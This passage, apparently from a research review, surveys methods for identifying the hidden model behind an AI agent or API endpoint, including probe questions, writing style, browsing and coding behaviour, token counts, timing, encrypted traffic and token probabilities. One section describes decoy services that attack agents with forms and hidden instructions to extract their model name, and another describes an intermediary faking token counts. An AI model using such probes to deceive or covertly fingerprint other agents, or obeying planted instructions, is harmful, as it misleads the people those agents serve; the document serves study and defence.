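The number of questions needed varied widely between models. One question was enough to identify Claude Opus 5 with 99% accuracy, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed 19. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, which the test often confused at ten questions, needed 18 and 21. At 21 questions, the test mistook Grok 4.5 for Grok 4.6 in 0.2% of trials and made the reverse mistake in 0.5%. If a short test identifies either Grok model, the observer should therefore ask more questions before choosing a copy.

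The questions also worked on models that had not helped to design them. With ten questions, accuracy was 99.7% for the seven models that had helped and 98.8% for the 18 others. Accuracy after ten answers fell to 94.1% when agents ran on real harnesses.

Yan and colleagues drew the 1,000 trials behind each figure from a single set of stored answers. Their 95% confidence interval is only about a quarter of a percentage point wide at ten questions, but it doesn't account for how the results might change if they collected the answers again.

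CAPTA reached 99.0% with ten answers, compared with Parikh's 54.5%, but it chose among 25 models instead of 94, used carefully selected questions instead of random ones, and had about 50 answers per question in each profile instead of six. Nobody has run both methods on the same models, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the multiple-choice format.

### Comparing whole distributions

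If answers are easy to get, the observer can ask a few questions many times and compare the full distributions of answers. Bruckner (2026) did this with 165 models in *One Token Is Enough*. He used ten tasks, such as naming a random number, a favourite colour or the result of a coin flip, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Most models answered each of the 40 combinations of task and language 30 times.

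Models are bad at answering randomly, and each has its own bias. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly 53, while GPT-4o answered mainly 42, 37 and 57. The median Jensen–Shannon distance between two halves of one model's answers was 0.075, compared with 0.489 between halves from different models.

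Bruckner used these distances mainly for verification. A customer collects answers from a trusted source of model X and from an endpoint advertised as serving X, then accepts that the endpoint serves X if the distance between the two sets of answers is below a threshold. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false rejection and false acceptance are equally common.

| Combinations of task and language | Equal error rate |
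|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 7.3% |

An error rate of 7.3% is useful for checking one claim but would work poorly for identifying an unknown model. An observer who tested an agent against all 165 names at that threshold would accept the right name about 93% of the time, along with about 12 wrong ones. Picking only the closest profile would avoid these extra matches, but Bruckner didn't report how often the closest profile is the exact model. He reported that the closest other model came from the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

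The test is cheap, since Bruckner collected all 326,047 answers for $34.44. But it needs many more queries than the likelihood method, because even eight combinations with 15 answers each take 120 queries. He also excluded models that can't answer without reasoning first, because he wanted the model's immediate choice of word. His results therefore provide little evidence of how well the method would work on those models.

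### Probes that follow the conversation

All the probes so far are fixed in advance, and a seller's agent may refuse to discuss anything except its product. *AdaptPrint* starts from the agent's own subject instead. A separate language model writes a question that suits the service and leads most answers along a similar path. A shopping assistant, for example, might have to compare two products for a customer with particular needs. The method then compares the agent's reply with those of 27 candidate models in three ways:

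- **Direct probing:** Each candidate answers the same question.
- **Continuation probing:** Each candidate receives the first part of the agent's reply and continues it, and the program compares the result with what the agent actually wrote next. It does this from three different points in the reply and keeps the best two scores.
- **Follow-up probing:** The observer asks the agent a further question about its reply. Each candidate answers that question too, with the agent's first reply in view.

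The continuation and follow-up probes are meant to reduce the effect of the hidden system prompt. The agent's first reply already reflects that prompt, so a candidate model that sees the reply gets some of the same context. In a small preliminary test with four models, each model generally gave its own replies a higher probability than the other three did, which supports the idea that a model fits its own text best.

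The program measures similarity by averaging two scores. One reflects how close the replies are in meaning, according to a text-embedding model, and the other reflects how many short sequences of words they share. The program picks the candidate with the highest total.

*AdaptPrint*'s main test combined 12 target models with 18 system prompts, for 216 cases. The method identified the right model in 56% to 66% of cases when it started from one question, depending on the question. With three starting questions, each with its follow-up, it identified the right model in 80.6% of cases and placed it among the top three in 90.3%. Each of the three kinds of probe reached only 62% to 68% alone, so they evidently pick up partly different information.

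In the same test, LLMmap identified 36.6% of the models, far below the 95% in its own evaluation. Part of the difference arises because *AdaptPrint* collected the reference answers to LLMmap's questions under one general system prompt. When the references came from all the other system prompts and only the 12 target models were candidates, LLMmap rose to 57.4% and *AdaptPrint* to 87.0%. *AdaptPrint*'s developers chose this test for their own method, so the exact gap deserves some scepticism. The results still show that high accuracy may not carry over to other models and longer instructions.

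The result can also depend on how the program measures similarity. *AdaptPrint* did badly on MiMo-V2.5, which often writes much longer replies than the other models. Extra text lowers the share of word sequences that two replies have in common, even when both come from the same model. A different measure that ignores the candidate's extra text identified MiMo-V2.5 in 13 of 18 cases, but using it for all the models cut overall accuracy to 32.4%.

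For a buyer in a negotiation, *AdaptPrint*'s probes are the easiest to use. A question about delivery times and order sizes, followed by another about the answer, would look like ordinary bargaining. An off-topic filter rejected 3 of 54 generated questions, while LLMmap's questions failed 133 of 144 checks. The buyer has to query all the candidate models again for each agent, because their answers depend on what the agent said, but the procedure costs an average of about four cents per agent.

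## Identifying a model from how its agent writes and acts

An observer who can't question an agent can still learn something about its model from how the agent writes and works, because models differ in both. The observer needs examples of known models doing similar work, and usually more than a few seconds of the unknown agent's activity.

### Word choice, layout and opening words

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each model and tested it on 1,000 others. From a single response, it identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

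That test had one model per vendor. Models from the same vendor are harder to tell apart. Accuracy among four sizes of Qwen2.5 was 59.8%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

To find where the differences lie, Sun and colleagues stripped the responses down in several ways and trained a new classifier on what was left.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy with five models |
|---|---|
| The full response | 97.1% |
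| The words, without punctuation or layout | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The layout, with all the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |

Most of the signal is in word choice. GPT-4o tended to use "such as", "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on", and used common words such as "the" and "and" less often than the other models. Layout also helps. GPT-4o often used headings and put the key point of each list item in bold, while Claude often used no bold. These patterns come from 2024 models, so an observer today should collect new samples rather than rely on them.

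The models also differ in what they include in their responses. A new classifier was still right 91.4% of the time after another model had paraphrased every response, and 58.1% of the time after each response had been summarized in one paragraph.

A simple classifier can be enough to identify a model. In Sun and colleagues' test, one that used only single words and pairs of words reached 85.5% accuracy. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) had already used short sequences of characters, words and parts of speech to distinguish two models' writing from each other's and from human writing.

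The target's text can be short. The first token alone gave about 50% accuracy, and the gains levelled off after about 256 tokens, or roughly 200 English words. When four small open-weight models had to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%. The references require more text, because with just ten training samples, accuracy among those four models was about 40%. The references don't have to cover exactly the same subjects as the target's text, since classifiers trained on one collection of prompts were right 88% to 99% of the time on another.

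A classifier of this kind always picks one of the models it was trained on. When Sun and colleagues left Grok-2 out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok-2's responses to ChatGPT.

### Clicks, scrolls and pauses

A browsing agent may give a website no text beyond a few search terms. In *Known By Their Actions* (2026), Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues tested whether a site could still identify the model. They added a small script to each page that logged every click, scroll, key press and page change, with its time in milliseconds. They ignored the browser's name and network address, which an agent can fake, and assumed the site had already detected that its visitor was an agent.

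The researchers computed 41 features from each session. Some count events, such as clicks or pages visited. Others describe timing, such as the delay before the first action and how much the gaps between actions vary. The rest cover how far the agent scrolls and how often it turns back, where on the screen it clicks, and how many of its key presses are Enter, Tab or similar keys.

Fourteen models did the same tasks on the same harness. Two task sets required them to answer questions from Wikipedia, and two to choose products on Amazon. The best classifier, which combines many small decision trees, produced these results:

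| Task set | Website | Average F1 | Best-identified model | Worst-identified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHop | Wikipedia | 79.4% | Seed-2.0-Lite, 96.1% | Qwen3.5-9B, 63.7% |
| FRAMES | Wikipedia | 75.3% | Qwen3.5-27B, 97.4% | Gemini 3 Flash, 52.7% |
| WebShop | Amazon | 74.2% | Seed-2.0-Lite, 93.4% | GLM-4.6V-Flash, 45.4% |
| DeepShop | Amazon | 72.6% | Qwen3.5-27B, 87.7% | Gemma-4-26B, 57.6% |

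F1 combines two rates. Recall is the share of a model's sessions that the classifier attributes to it, and precision is the share of sessions attributed to the model that really are its own:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A classifier that identifies a model with 90% precision and 50% recall has an F1 of 64%, while random guessing among 14 models gives about 7%. The paper's headline figure of 96% is for Seed-2.0-Lite on one task set, so the averages are a better guide to what a site could expect. A model's skill at the task had no visible effect on how easy it was to identify. UI-TARS-1.5-7B was among the easiest, though it answered only 3% of the FRAMES questions correctly.

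Timing contributed most to the identification, especially how much the gaps between actions varied, the average gap between clicks, and the delay before the first action. This is a worry, because an agent's speed depends on the machines that serve its model as well as on the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues therefore ran three open-weight models on two different serving programs, trained a classifier on sessions from one and tested it on the other. F1 was 83% to 84% with all the features and 70% to 73% without timing, where guessing gives 33%. The actions themselves evidently carry information. But Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't vary the hardware or its location, so timing may be less reliable when a deployer uses another provider. (Random delays also weaken the classifier, until the site retrains it on delayed sessions.)

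The site has to observe many events to identify the model well. Average F1 was 27% after 10 events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100, compared with 75% for complete sessions. An agent that visits one product page and leaves would reveal little about its model.

Accuracy also depends on where the reference sessions came from. A classifier trained on one task set scored 41% to 56% on the other set from the same website, and about 26% to 30% on the other website. Training on both of a site's task sets brought the score back to between 71% and 81%. Changing the harness reduced accuracy to about chance, so the site needs examples of each model on each harness it expects to see. Collecting all the sessions took about three days and $2,890 in model fees, but retraining took about three seconds.

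Models that the site has never seen are a harder problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues left out one model at a time and measured how often a session from that model looked less familiar than a session from a known one, where 50% is chance. Most models scored above 60%, and GPT-5.4 reached 84% on one task set. But Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when the classifier had been trained on it, scored between 38% and 47% on three of the four sets, so a site seeing it for the first time would probably mistake it for a known model.

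### Paperwork as a test

A company can learn more if it requires something in writing before it releases what the agent wants. The decoy services for attacking agents in *Say Shibboleth* work this way. Pasquini and colleagues define the discriminative power δ of a request g as:

δ(g) = average of TV(what agent a enters in g, what agent b enters in g), over pairs of different agents a and b

Here, an agent is a particular combination of model and harness. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two agents' probabilities for any set of entries. It is 0 if both agents fill in the request with the same probabilities and 1 if their entries never overlap.

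Suppose a form asks for a job title. Agent a writes "engineer" 70% of the time and "analyst" 30%, while agent b writes "engineer" 20% of the time and "analyst" 80%. The distance is 0.5. An observer who knows these rates and thinks the two agents are equally likely can identify the agent from one form with a probability of (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2, or 75%.

Nobody can calculate δ for a page of free text, because the possible entries are endless. Pasquini and colleagues approximated it by simulation. One language model designed a service, and five others attacked it three times each. Another model tried to sort the resulting records by attacker. The designer then revised the service, partly based on interviews in which the attacking agents explained what had made them suspicious.

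One finished service is disguised as an internal change desk. To get what it wants, an agent must name its model and harness, then write an implementation plan, a notice to the control room, a backout plan and a message to the site engineer. This gives the defender the agent's claimed model and harness, along with several samples of its writing.

The program cuts the agent's prose into sequences of two to five characters and gives more weight to the unusual ones. It averages the results over everything the agent wrote and finds the known model with the most similar average. Adding a model takes only a few recorded runs. Prose analysis alone named the right model among 15 in 36% to 54% of runs, compared with about 7% for guessing, and placed it in the top three in 54% to 78%. Some models were much easier to identify than others. With all services pooled, accuracy was 81% for Grok 4.6 and 21%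 for GLM-5.3.

This is far below the 97% that Sun and colleagues reported, but Pasquini and colleagues had a harder task. They had three times as many candidates, including close relatives such as GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, and only a few reference runs for each. The results therefore don't show that newer models write more alike than older ones.

The declared names were much more accurate, at 84% to 90%. That is surprising, since only 8% of answers gave the exact model when Yan and colleagues tested plain identity questions. I suspect many harnesses give the model its own identifier, and the agents had a reason to look for it, because the service rejected placeholders, the names of retired models, and entries in the wrong format.

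Agents often tried several names. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 gave six names of older models before its own. Taking the first name an agent gave would have been right in 76% of runs, while taking the first acceptable name was right in 89%.

The overall accuracy of 90% to 92% comes from using the name an agent declares when that name is acceptable, and using its writing otherwise. Most of that accuracy therefore depends on agents telling the truth, which a deployer can prevent by supplying a false name.

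Whether agents disclosed their model depended heavily on where the request appeared. Agents gave their true model name in 14 of 15 runs when the connection procedure included a required field for the model. None did so in 30 runs when hidden instructions in the service's text told them to report it, and every agent recognised those instructions as an attack.

### Identifying the harness

Writing style reveals little about the harness, because the model writes the words. Pasquini and colleagues instead studied what the harness does without the model, such as masking passwords and cutting off slow commands. Harnesses differ in the format of the mask, the time limit, and whether they carry out several actions at once or one after another.

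An outsider can see the effects of all three. If a service shows an agent a password and the agent later tries to log in with a shortened version, the harness must have altered the password. A service can also delay its answer and time how long the caller waits before disconnecting. The program keeps only the harnesses that fit every observation.

The test service identified the right harness in 92% of runs, ranging from 87% for Hermes Agent and OpenClaw to 96% for Claude Code. In just under half of all runs, it had evidence that only the harness could have produced, and it was right in all of them. In most of the others, it relied on weaker signs that a model can imitate, for example by setting its own time limit for a command. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so its result may partly reflect that model's habits.

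### Coding agents

A coding agent makes many small choices, such as whether to run the tests and what to do when they fail. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents LIDAR, a method that identifies the agent's model from these choices. It is for customers who run a coding agent on their own computer but get its model from a remote provider. This is active identification, since the customer sets the tasks and sees every command and file change, but the tasks look like ordinary work.

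There are three tasks, each in two versions:

| What the task examines | The work | What changes in the second version |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Fix a function that mishandles blank text | The instructions require a test run before finishing |
| Recovery | Run the tests, then fix a function that identifies even numbers | The first test run fails with a temporary error |
| Conflict | Convert usernames to lower case | One of the supplied tests wrongly demands the original capitals |

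On the first task, DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and reported back. Kimi K2.7 read the file again after its edit, while MiniMax M3 looked for other places that used the function and ran the tests. An observer who saw only the corrected code would miss most of these differences.

LIDAR turns the six runs into 272 measurements and compares them with stored runs of each known model. It measures how far the new runs (x) lie from a stored reference (m) by:

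distance² = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)

The matrix Σ records how much the measurements vary, and vary together, when one model repeats the tasks. A difference therefore counts for more in something a model does consistently. Suppose two agents differ by two test runs. If the number of test runs usually varies by 0.5 for a given model, this adds (2 ÷ 0.5)² = 16 to the squared distance. If it usually varies by 4, it adds only 0.25. (This example ignores links between measurements.)

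Wang, Xie and colleagues tested 24 models from eight families on three harnesses, with separate references for each harness. For the open-set test, they registered 16 of the models, used four others to tune the detector, and kept the last four as unknowns.

| Harness | Right model among 24 | Registered models accepted under the right name | Unknown models wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 91.4% | 75.8% | 15.0% |
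| OpenHands | 98.9% | 70.8% | 11.7% |
| mini-swe-agent | 96.3% | 73.0% | 12.3% |

The result on mini-swe-agent is the most reassuring, because the method was designed on OpenCode and OpenHands and no settings were changed for mini-swe-agent. LLMmap's fixed questions identified only 45% to 57% of the models through the same harnesses.

The last two columns give a balanced accuracy of about 80%, the average of the share of registered models correctly accepted and the share of unknown models correctly rejected. The test was demanding because each unknown model had two close relatives on file, but it included only four unknown models, so the rates could easily differ for others. A customer can make the detector stricter, and one such setting cut wrong acceptances to 2.5% but also lowered correct acceptances to 58.8%.

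Using LIDAR requires knowing the harness and seeing the agent's steps. A client who hires an outside coding service would probably see only the finished work, and Wang, Xie and colleagues did not test that case.

### What a negotiator could use

None of these experiments involved a negotiation, so how well the methods would work in one is partly guesswork. Wang, Xie and colleagues mention earlier work that infers a chat agent's model and system prompt from a conversation of several turns, which is closer to a negotiation than clicks or code are.

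Short messages are hard to attribute, since almost any model might write "We can offer 58 dollars with delivery in three weeks." Ten messages of 25 words would exceed the roughly 200 words at which accuracy levelled off in Sun and colleagues' study. But the same hidden instructions would shape all ten, so they would probably be weaker evidence than one unconstrained answer of the same total length.

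I expect a seller's bargaining moves, such as how much it concedes and when it walks away, to be weaker evidence of its base model than a coding agent's choices, though the two seem analogous. LIDAR gives every model the same task, whereas a seller's deployer sets its lowest price and deadline, which directly affect its offers.

A buyer could prepare by running practice negotiations with each candidate model under many different seller instructions and storing the messages as references. Variety matters because Lugoloobi and colleagues found that references from a single kind of task worked poorly on another.

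The buyer could also ask for more text. Purchasing departments routinely require suppliers to explain a price increase or submit a quality plan, and these documents would resemble the paperwork Pasquini and colleagues collected. If the results were similar to theirs, the right model would be among the top three candidates somewhat more than half the time. The buyer could then rehearse against all three and choose an opening offer that does reasonably well against each.

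## Token counts, timing and other traces of the serving system

The token counts on an API customer's bill and the speed of a reply can help identify a model whose name is hidden, because neither depends on the model's self-description.

### Why token counts differ

Tokenizers have different vocabularies, so a long English word may be one token in one model and three in another. Models with different tokenizers therefore split the same message into different numbers of tokens, and their providers bill by that number. When Parikh sent the same three short messages to two models, Llama 4 Maverick's providers billed 15, 40 and 21 tokens, and Gemma 4's billed 20, 43 and 24.

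These totals include text that the customer never sees. The serving software puts markers around each message, and the provider may add a hidden system prompt. If the hidden text is the same every time, it adds the same number of tokens every time, so an observer can remove its effect by subtraction. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, sets out the argument formally. Write T(x) for the number of tokens in a text x. The count that endpoint A reports for a message u is:

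count(A, u) = T(hidden text of A) + T(u)

If endpoint B uses the same tokenizer, subtracting its count gives:

count(A, u) − count(B, u) = T(hidden text of A) − T(hidden text of B)

When two models share a tokenizer, the message's token count, T(u), cancels, so the difference between their total counts is the same for a three-word question and a page of Chinese. If the tokenizers differ, T(u) doesn't cancel and the difference varies by message. Between Gemma 4 and Llama 4 Maverick, it was 5, 3 and 3 tokens on three messages.

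The derivation assumes that the hidden text never changes, that the endpoint reports its true counts, and that a marker keeps the tokenizer from joining the end of the hidden text to the start of the message. If any of these assumptions fails, the difference in token counts between two endpoints with the same tokenizer can vary from message to message.

A constant difference doesn't strictly prove a shared tokenizer, because two tokenizers may happen to agree on the chosen texts, especially short questions, which leave little room for the counts to diverge. Xi therefore requires exactly the same difference over several short questions, a long Chinese text and a long English text. If the unknown endpoint's count for a text changes when the text is sent again, Xi discards that text before comparing candidates.

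### Ox Alpha

On 20 August 2026, a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter. Its listing said only that an outside provider ran it and wished to remain anonymous. Users tried about 300 times to get it to identify itself and never got a credible answer.

Xi began by comparing the limits in Ox Alpha's listing with those in OpenRouter's catalogue of 23 August, which had 422 entries. Ox Alpha was one of 48 entries with a context window, the most text a model can handle at once, of 1,048,576 tokens. Only six of those also had a maximum output of 131,072 tokens, and only three of the six had matching reasoning settings: Ox Alpha itself, GLM-5.3 and an entry named glm-latest. GLM is the model line of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai.

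Xi also reports that adding input types leaves a single match. But that match appears to be Ox Alpha's own entry, because Ox Alpha's listing included video and its public counterpart's did not.

Declared limits are fairly reliable evidence. Xi compared the launch listings of ten other anonymous releases with the official specifications of the models behind them. Seven matched exactly and two differed by less than 1%. The exception was Polaris Alpha, which listed 262,144 tokens of context, while GPT-5.1 officially had 400,000. (Most of the ten listings had partly given away the model's identity, so this was a check on the listings and not on Xi's ability to identify an unknown model.)

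Xi then ran the token test on the candidates and on several models from other companies.

| Model compared with Ox Alpha | Difference on short questions | Difference over all 20 texts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 75 | 75 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75 | 75 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 75 | 69 to 77 |
| Hy3 | 72 | 68 to 77 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 5 |

An observer who used only short questions and tolerated a spread of two tokens would have accepted all five models. Step 3.7 Flash showed the same 75 tokens as the GLM models. On the full set of texts, only the GLM models kept a constant difference. Three more models, from the Ernie, MiMo and Qwen lines, also failed this test.

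In a separate run of 16 texts, Ox Alpha's token count differed from GLM's by 75 on 15 texts. Ox Alpha's count for the remaining text fell from 105 to 20 when the test was repeated, so Xi discarded it. Xi credits Shrey, a community investigator, with first reporting the constant offset, and claims credit only for the requirement to use long texts and the rules around it.

By 23 August, the evidence pointed to Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 line. The token test had identified only the model family, because GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 gave the same result, so the evidence for the version came from the catalogue.

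On 26 August, Zhipu AI announced that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. Xi had predicted the company and the version line but not the Flash variant. Xi had not published a sealed prediction beforehand, so the claim rests on dated measurement files.

The missing detail would have mattered to a buyer who wanted to rehearse. GLM-5.3-Flash keeps the tokenizer of the GLM-5 generation but has a new architecture, so a buyer who had practised on GLM-5.3 would have used a closely related but different model.

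The next day, Xi sent four of the texts to the released model through both OpenRouter and Zhipu AI's own API. For each text, Ox Alpha's earlier count was exactly 75 tokens higher. A short question, for example, had counted as 102 tokens on Ox Alpha but was 27 on the released model, and the long Chinese text was 198 against 123. The released model also readily gave its name. The 75 extra tokens may have included an instruction to conceal the name, but token counts alone can't confirm that.

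Identifying Ox Alpha is only one success, so it doesn't establish an accuracy rate. Another anonymous model, Big Pickle, had been available through the coding service OpenCode Zen since November 2025 and was still unidentified in late August 2026. The service gave Xi no usable token counts, so the only evidence was a declared context window of 200,000 tokens. That fits GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, and Xi had low to medium confidence in the match.

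### When related models fail the test

The token test looks less dependable on a wider range of models. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, asked whether it could tell if two endpoints serve models from the same family. Chen chose 24 pairs of endpoints, half of them from the same family according to their public names, and sent each pair 30 texts in three separate runs. The texts included English, Chinese, program code, emoji and long repeated passages. Each run received a score:

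score = share of texts on which the difference equals its most common value

If the difference is 75 tokens on 24 of the 30 texts and something else on the other six, the score is 0.8. Chen averaged each pair's three scores and used 12 of the pairs to set a threshold. Related pairs scored between 0.79 and 1, and unrelated pairs between 0.27 and 0.53, so a threshold of 0.725 separated the two groups. Chen fixed that threshold before scoring the other 12 pairs.

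| | Development pairs | Holdout pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that Chen could measure | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Related pairs recognised | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| Unrelated pairs rejected | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |

Half the holdout pairs dropped out because Chen required enough valid counts in all three runs. Three pairs hit per-account limits on requests per minute. Two included a Gemini endpoint that returned answers without token counts, and one included an endpoint that the account's data-policy settings ruled out. Chen rightly treats these pairs as unmeasured rather than as failed matches. Even a paying customer may therefore be unable to run the test.

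The two missed pairs were Qwen3.8 Flash with Qwen3.8 27B, which scored 0.54, and dated releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 0.43. A company can change the tokenizer or the hidden markers without changing the family name. Chen lists both changes as possible causes, along with extra image handling and a change of provider behind the same name, but the experiment can't separate them.

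A change of provider is at least plausible. In the development set, one Qwen3 pair had a constant difference in two runs, but in the third only two-thirds of the texts agreed. The models presumably stayed the same between runs, so something about how providers served them probably changed. Parikh found that some of OpenRouter's providers billed 79 tokens more than others for the same message to DeepSeek V4 Flash. If OpenRouter had switched between such providers during a run, the difference would have jumped by 79 tokens even if the model stayed the same. A customer can reduce this risk by pinning every request to one provider.

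Chen's score was also more lenient than Xi's rule. Three of the six related development pairs averaged below 1, so a rule requiring exactly the same difference every time would have missed them too. With only four related holdout pairs, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 15% to 85%.

A constant difference in token counts over long and varied texts is strong evidence that two models share a tokenizer, but a varying difference is weak evidence that they are unrelated. The evidence on false matches is weaker than it appears, because Chen and Xi together made only 14 comparisons of unrelated models.

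A dishonest intermediary can also defeat the test. Xi set up an endpoint advertised as GLM-5.3 that passed each message to a Kimi model and reported the token counts GLM-5.3 would have given, so the difference from the real GLM-5.3's counts was always zero. The endpoint's answers revealed the substitution because they still identified the model as Kimi.

### Text that the customer didn't send

Token counts can also show that a provider has added hidden text. Parikh asked models "What is today's date?" through OpenRouter, without a system prompt, and recorded the number of input tokens billed.

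| Model | Input tokens billed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 90 to 93 |
| MiniMax M3 | 181 |
| Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 | 211 |
| Palmyra X5 | 243 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1,247 |

Grok 4.7's count exceeded GPT-4o's by 1,235 tokens on every message Parikh sent. Different tokenizers might explain a gap of a few tokens on such a short question, but not one this large. From the second call on, 1,152 of the billed tokens came from a cache, where a provider keeps text it has recently processed, so the hidden text must have been largely the same each time. Parikh couldn't read it or tell whether xAI or OpenRouter had added it.

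A buyer who rehearses against a copy of the seller's agent by using Grok 4.7 through OpenRouter is testing the model plus some 1,200 tokens of hidden text that someone else wrote. If the seller's agent uses the same route, the hidden text makes the copy more faithful. If the agent reaches the model another way, it may not receive that text, and the copy may behave differently from it.

A normal token count on the bill doesn't rule out hidden text. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 all gave the correct date, although each was billed for only 11 tokens. A model can't learn today's date from training, so these models must have received it in some way that the bill didn't show. GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models were also billed for 11 tokens but couldn't give the correct date.

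A token surplus also doesn't show that a provider has swapped the model. Parikh compared 95 endpoints with other endpoints that advertised the same model and found 19 with higher token counts. Fifteen of those 19 answered like the model they advertised. One of the other four advertised Llama 4 Maverick but billed 20, 43 and 24 tokens, the same counts as Gemma 4.

Customers can sometimes remove the hidden text by supplying their own system prompt. One Kimi K2.5 endpoint billed 19 more tokens than the others, but only one more when Parikh supplied a system prompt. Parikh's prompt probably replaced a default one.

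### The time between tokens

A language model produces one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the model's weights. Larger models usually take longer per pass, and models of similar size differ in speed because their architectures differ. When a provider streams a reply, sending each piece as soon as it is ready, the customer can measure the time between pieces.

In *LLMs Have Rhythm*, Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) measured these gaps for 16 small open-weight models. They ran each model on the same graphics card and observed its replies from the machine running it, from another machine on the local network, and from Sweden while the model ran in Qatar. The table gives the average gap in milliseconds for four of the models, with the standard deviation in brackets.

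| Model | Same machine | Local network | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.9 (0.4) | 3.2 (5.7) | 57 (101) |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.2 (0.6) | 6.4 (5.0) | 125 (187) |
| Mistral 7B | 6.3 (0.6) | 6.6 (5.5) | 115 (187) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.9 (0.7) | 10.3 (6.9) | 176 (306) |

On the same machine, the average gap between tokens distinguishes most of the models. Over the internet, the gaps vary so much that a simple average is of little use. The averages were also about 15 to 20 times longer. Distance alone can't explain this, because a constant delay affects every packet equally and leaves the gaps unchanged. The most likely reason is that many tokens travelled in the same packet, so the observer measured the time between packets rather than between tokens.

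Hardware affects the gaps between tokens as much as the model does. On the same computer's main processor, the gaps were 20 to 140 milliseconds, about ten times as long as on the graphics card. A reference profile from one kind of machine is therefore useless for identifying a model on another, unless the observer can correct for the difference.

The same model can also generate tokens more slowly at busy times. A commercial server usually works on many customers' replies at once, in a batch. Larger batches make better use of the hardware, but each customer tends to wait longer for each token. Alhazbi and colleagues didn't vary batch size or load in a controlled way.

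Alhazbi and colleagues tested ten commercial models through the OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral websites, as an ordinary user would reach them. They trained a neural network on 36 measurements of packet timing and size, taken over half-second windows, using about 50 minutes of traffic per model. They report F1 scores of 85% on traffic from another day, 74% on traffic from another country's network, and 71% through a VPN, which reroutes traffic and adds a layer of encryption. Random guessing would give about 10%.

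These results are good for such a noisy signal, but they probably overstate how well the method recognises a model. Each model ran only on its own developer's chosen servers, so the network may partly have learned to recognise the servers. Many of its mistakes were between models from the same company, which fits this explanation. The study didn't cover deployers who can choose among many providers for an open-weight model. The models tested were of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 generation, so an observer would need new profiles today.

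### What encryption leaves visible

An internet provider or anyone else who carries encrypted traffic still sees the size, direction and timing of its packets.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sent 60 prompts to each of ten open-weight models, 100 times per prompt, and recorded only the encrypted packets. Their classifier identified the right model 97.7% of the time. With 20 candidate models, its accuracy was 92.2%.

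To find out which measurements mattered, the researchers trained separate classifiers on each kind, using one recording for each model and prompt.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy with ten models |
|---|---|
| All 168 measurements | 95.7% |
| Bursts | 94.2% |
| Packet sizes | 87.8% |
| Timing | 66.5% |
| Total volume and direction | 30.2% |

A burst is an unbroken run of packets in one direction. In this experiment, the server sent each new piece of text as a separate message, so the bursts recorded how long each piece was and how the pieces followed one another. These features depend on the model's tokenizer and wording as well as its speed, which is probably why bursts were far more informative than timing alone.

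Part of this success may come from the test setup. The size of the smallest burst hardly varied within a model, but it took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that the serving software's records may explain this. For example, if every message included the model's name, models with longer names would send longer messages, and the classifier could tell models apart by the length of their names. A provider that used a different message format would remove that clue.

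The models were all small and all ran on the researchers' own server, so the test lacked the changing load, large batches and competing providers of a commercial service. Even on that server, in one version of the test, rewording the prompts lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, and changing the sampling temperature lowered it to between 75% and 89%.

The same packets can reveal what a conversation is about. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or inferred the topics of users' prompts from encrypted replies by 28 commercial and open models. A network observer might therefore learn that a company's agent is discussing a particular subject, even if the observer can't identify the model.

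### Token probabilities

Some APIs can return the probabilities that the model gave to each token and to its most likely alternatives. A single reply then provides the probabilities that the counting methods estimate from many replies. Suppose an endpoint is asked to name a colour and returns 74% for "red" and 20% for "blue". Without these numbers, an observer who asked 100 times would know the share of "red" only to within about nine percentage points.

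Probabilities can also reveal the size of part of the model. A typical model's last step multiplies a list of d internal numbers by a fixed table to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may have more than 100,000 tokens, but the scores can vary in only d independent ways. Someone who collects enough complete lists of scores can work out d, which narrows the candidates. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this property on commercial models. An API that returns only the few most likely tokens reveals much less, unless the customer can influence the scores and use that to reconstruct the rest.

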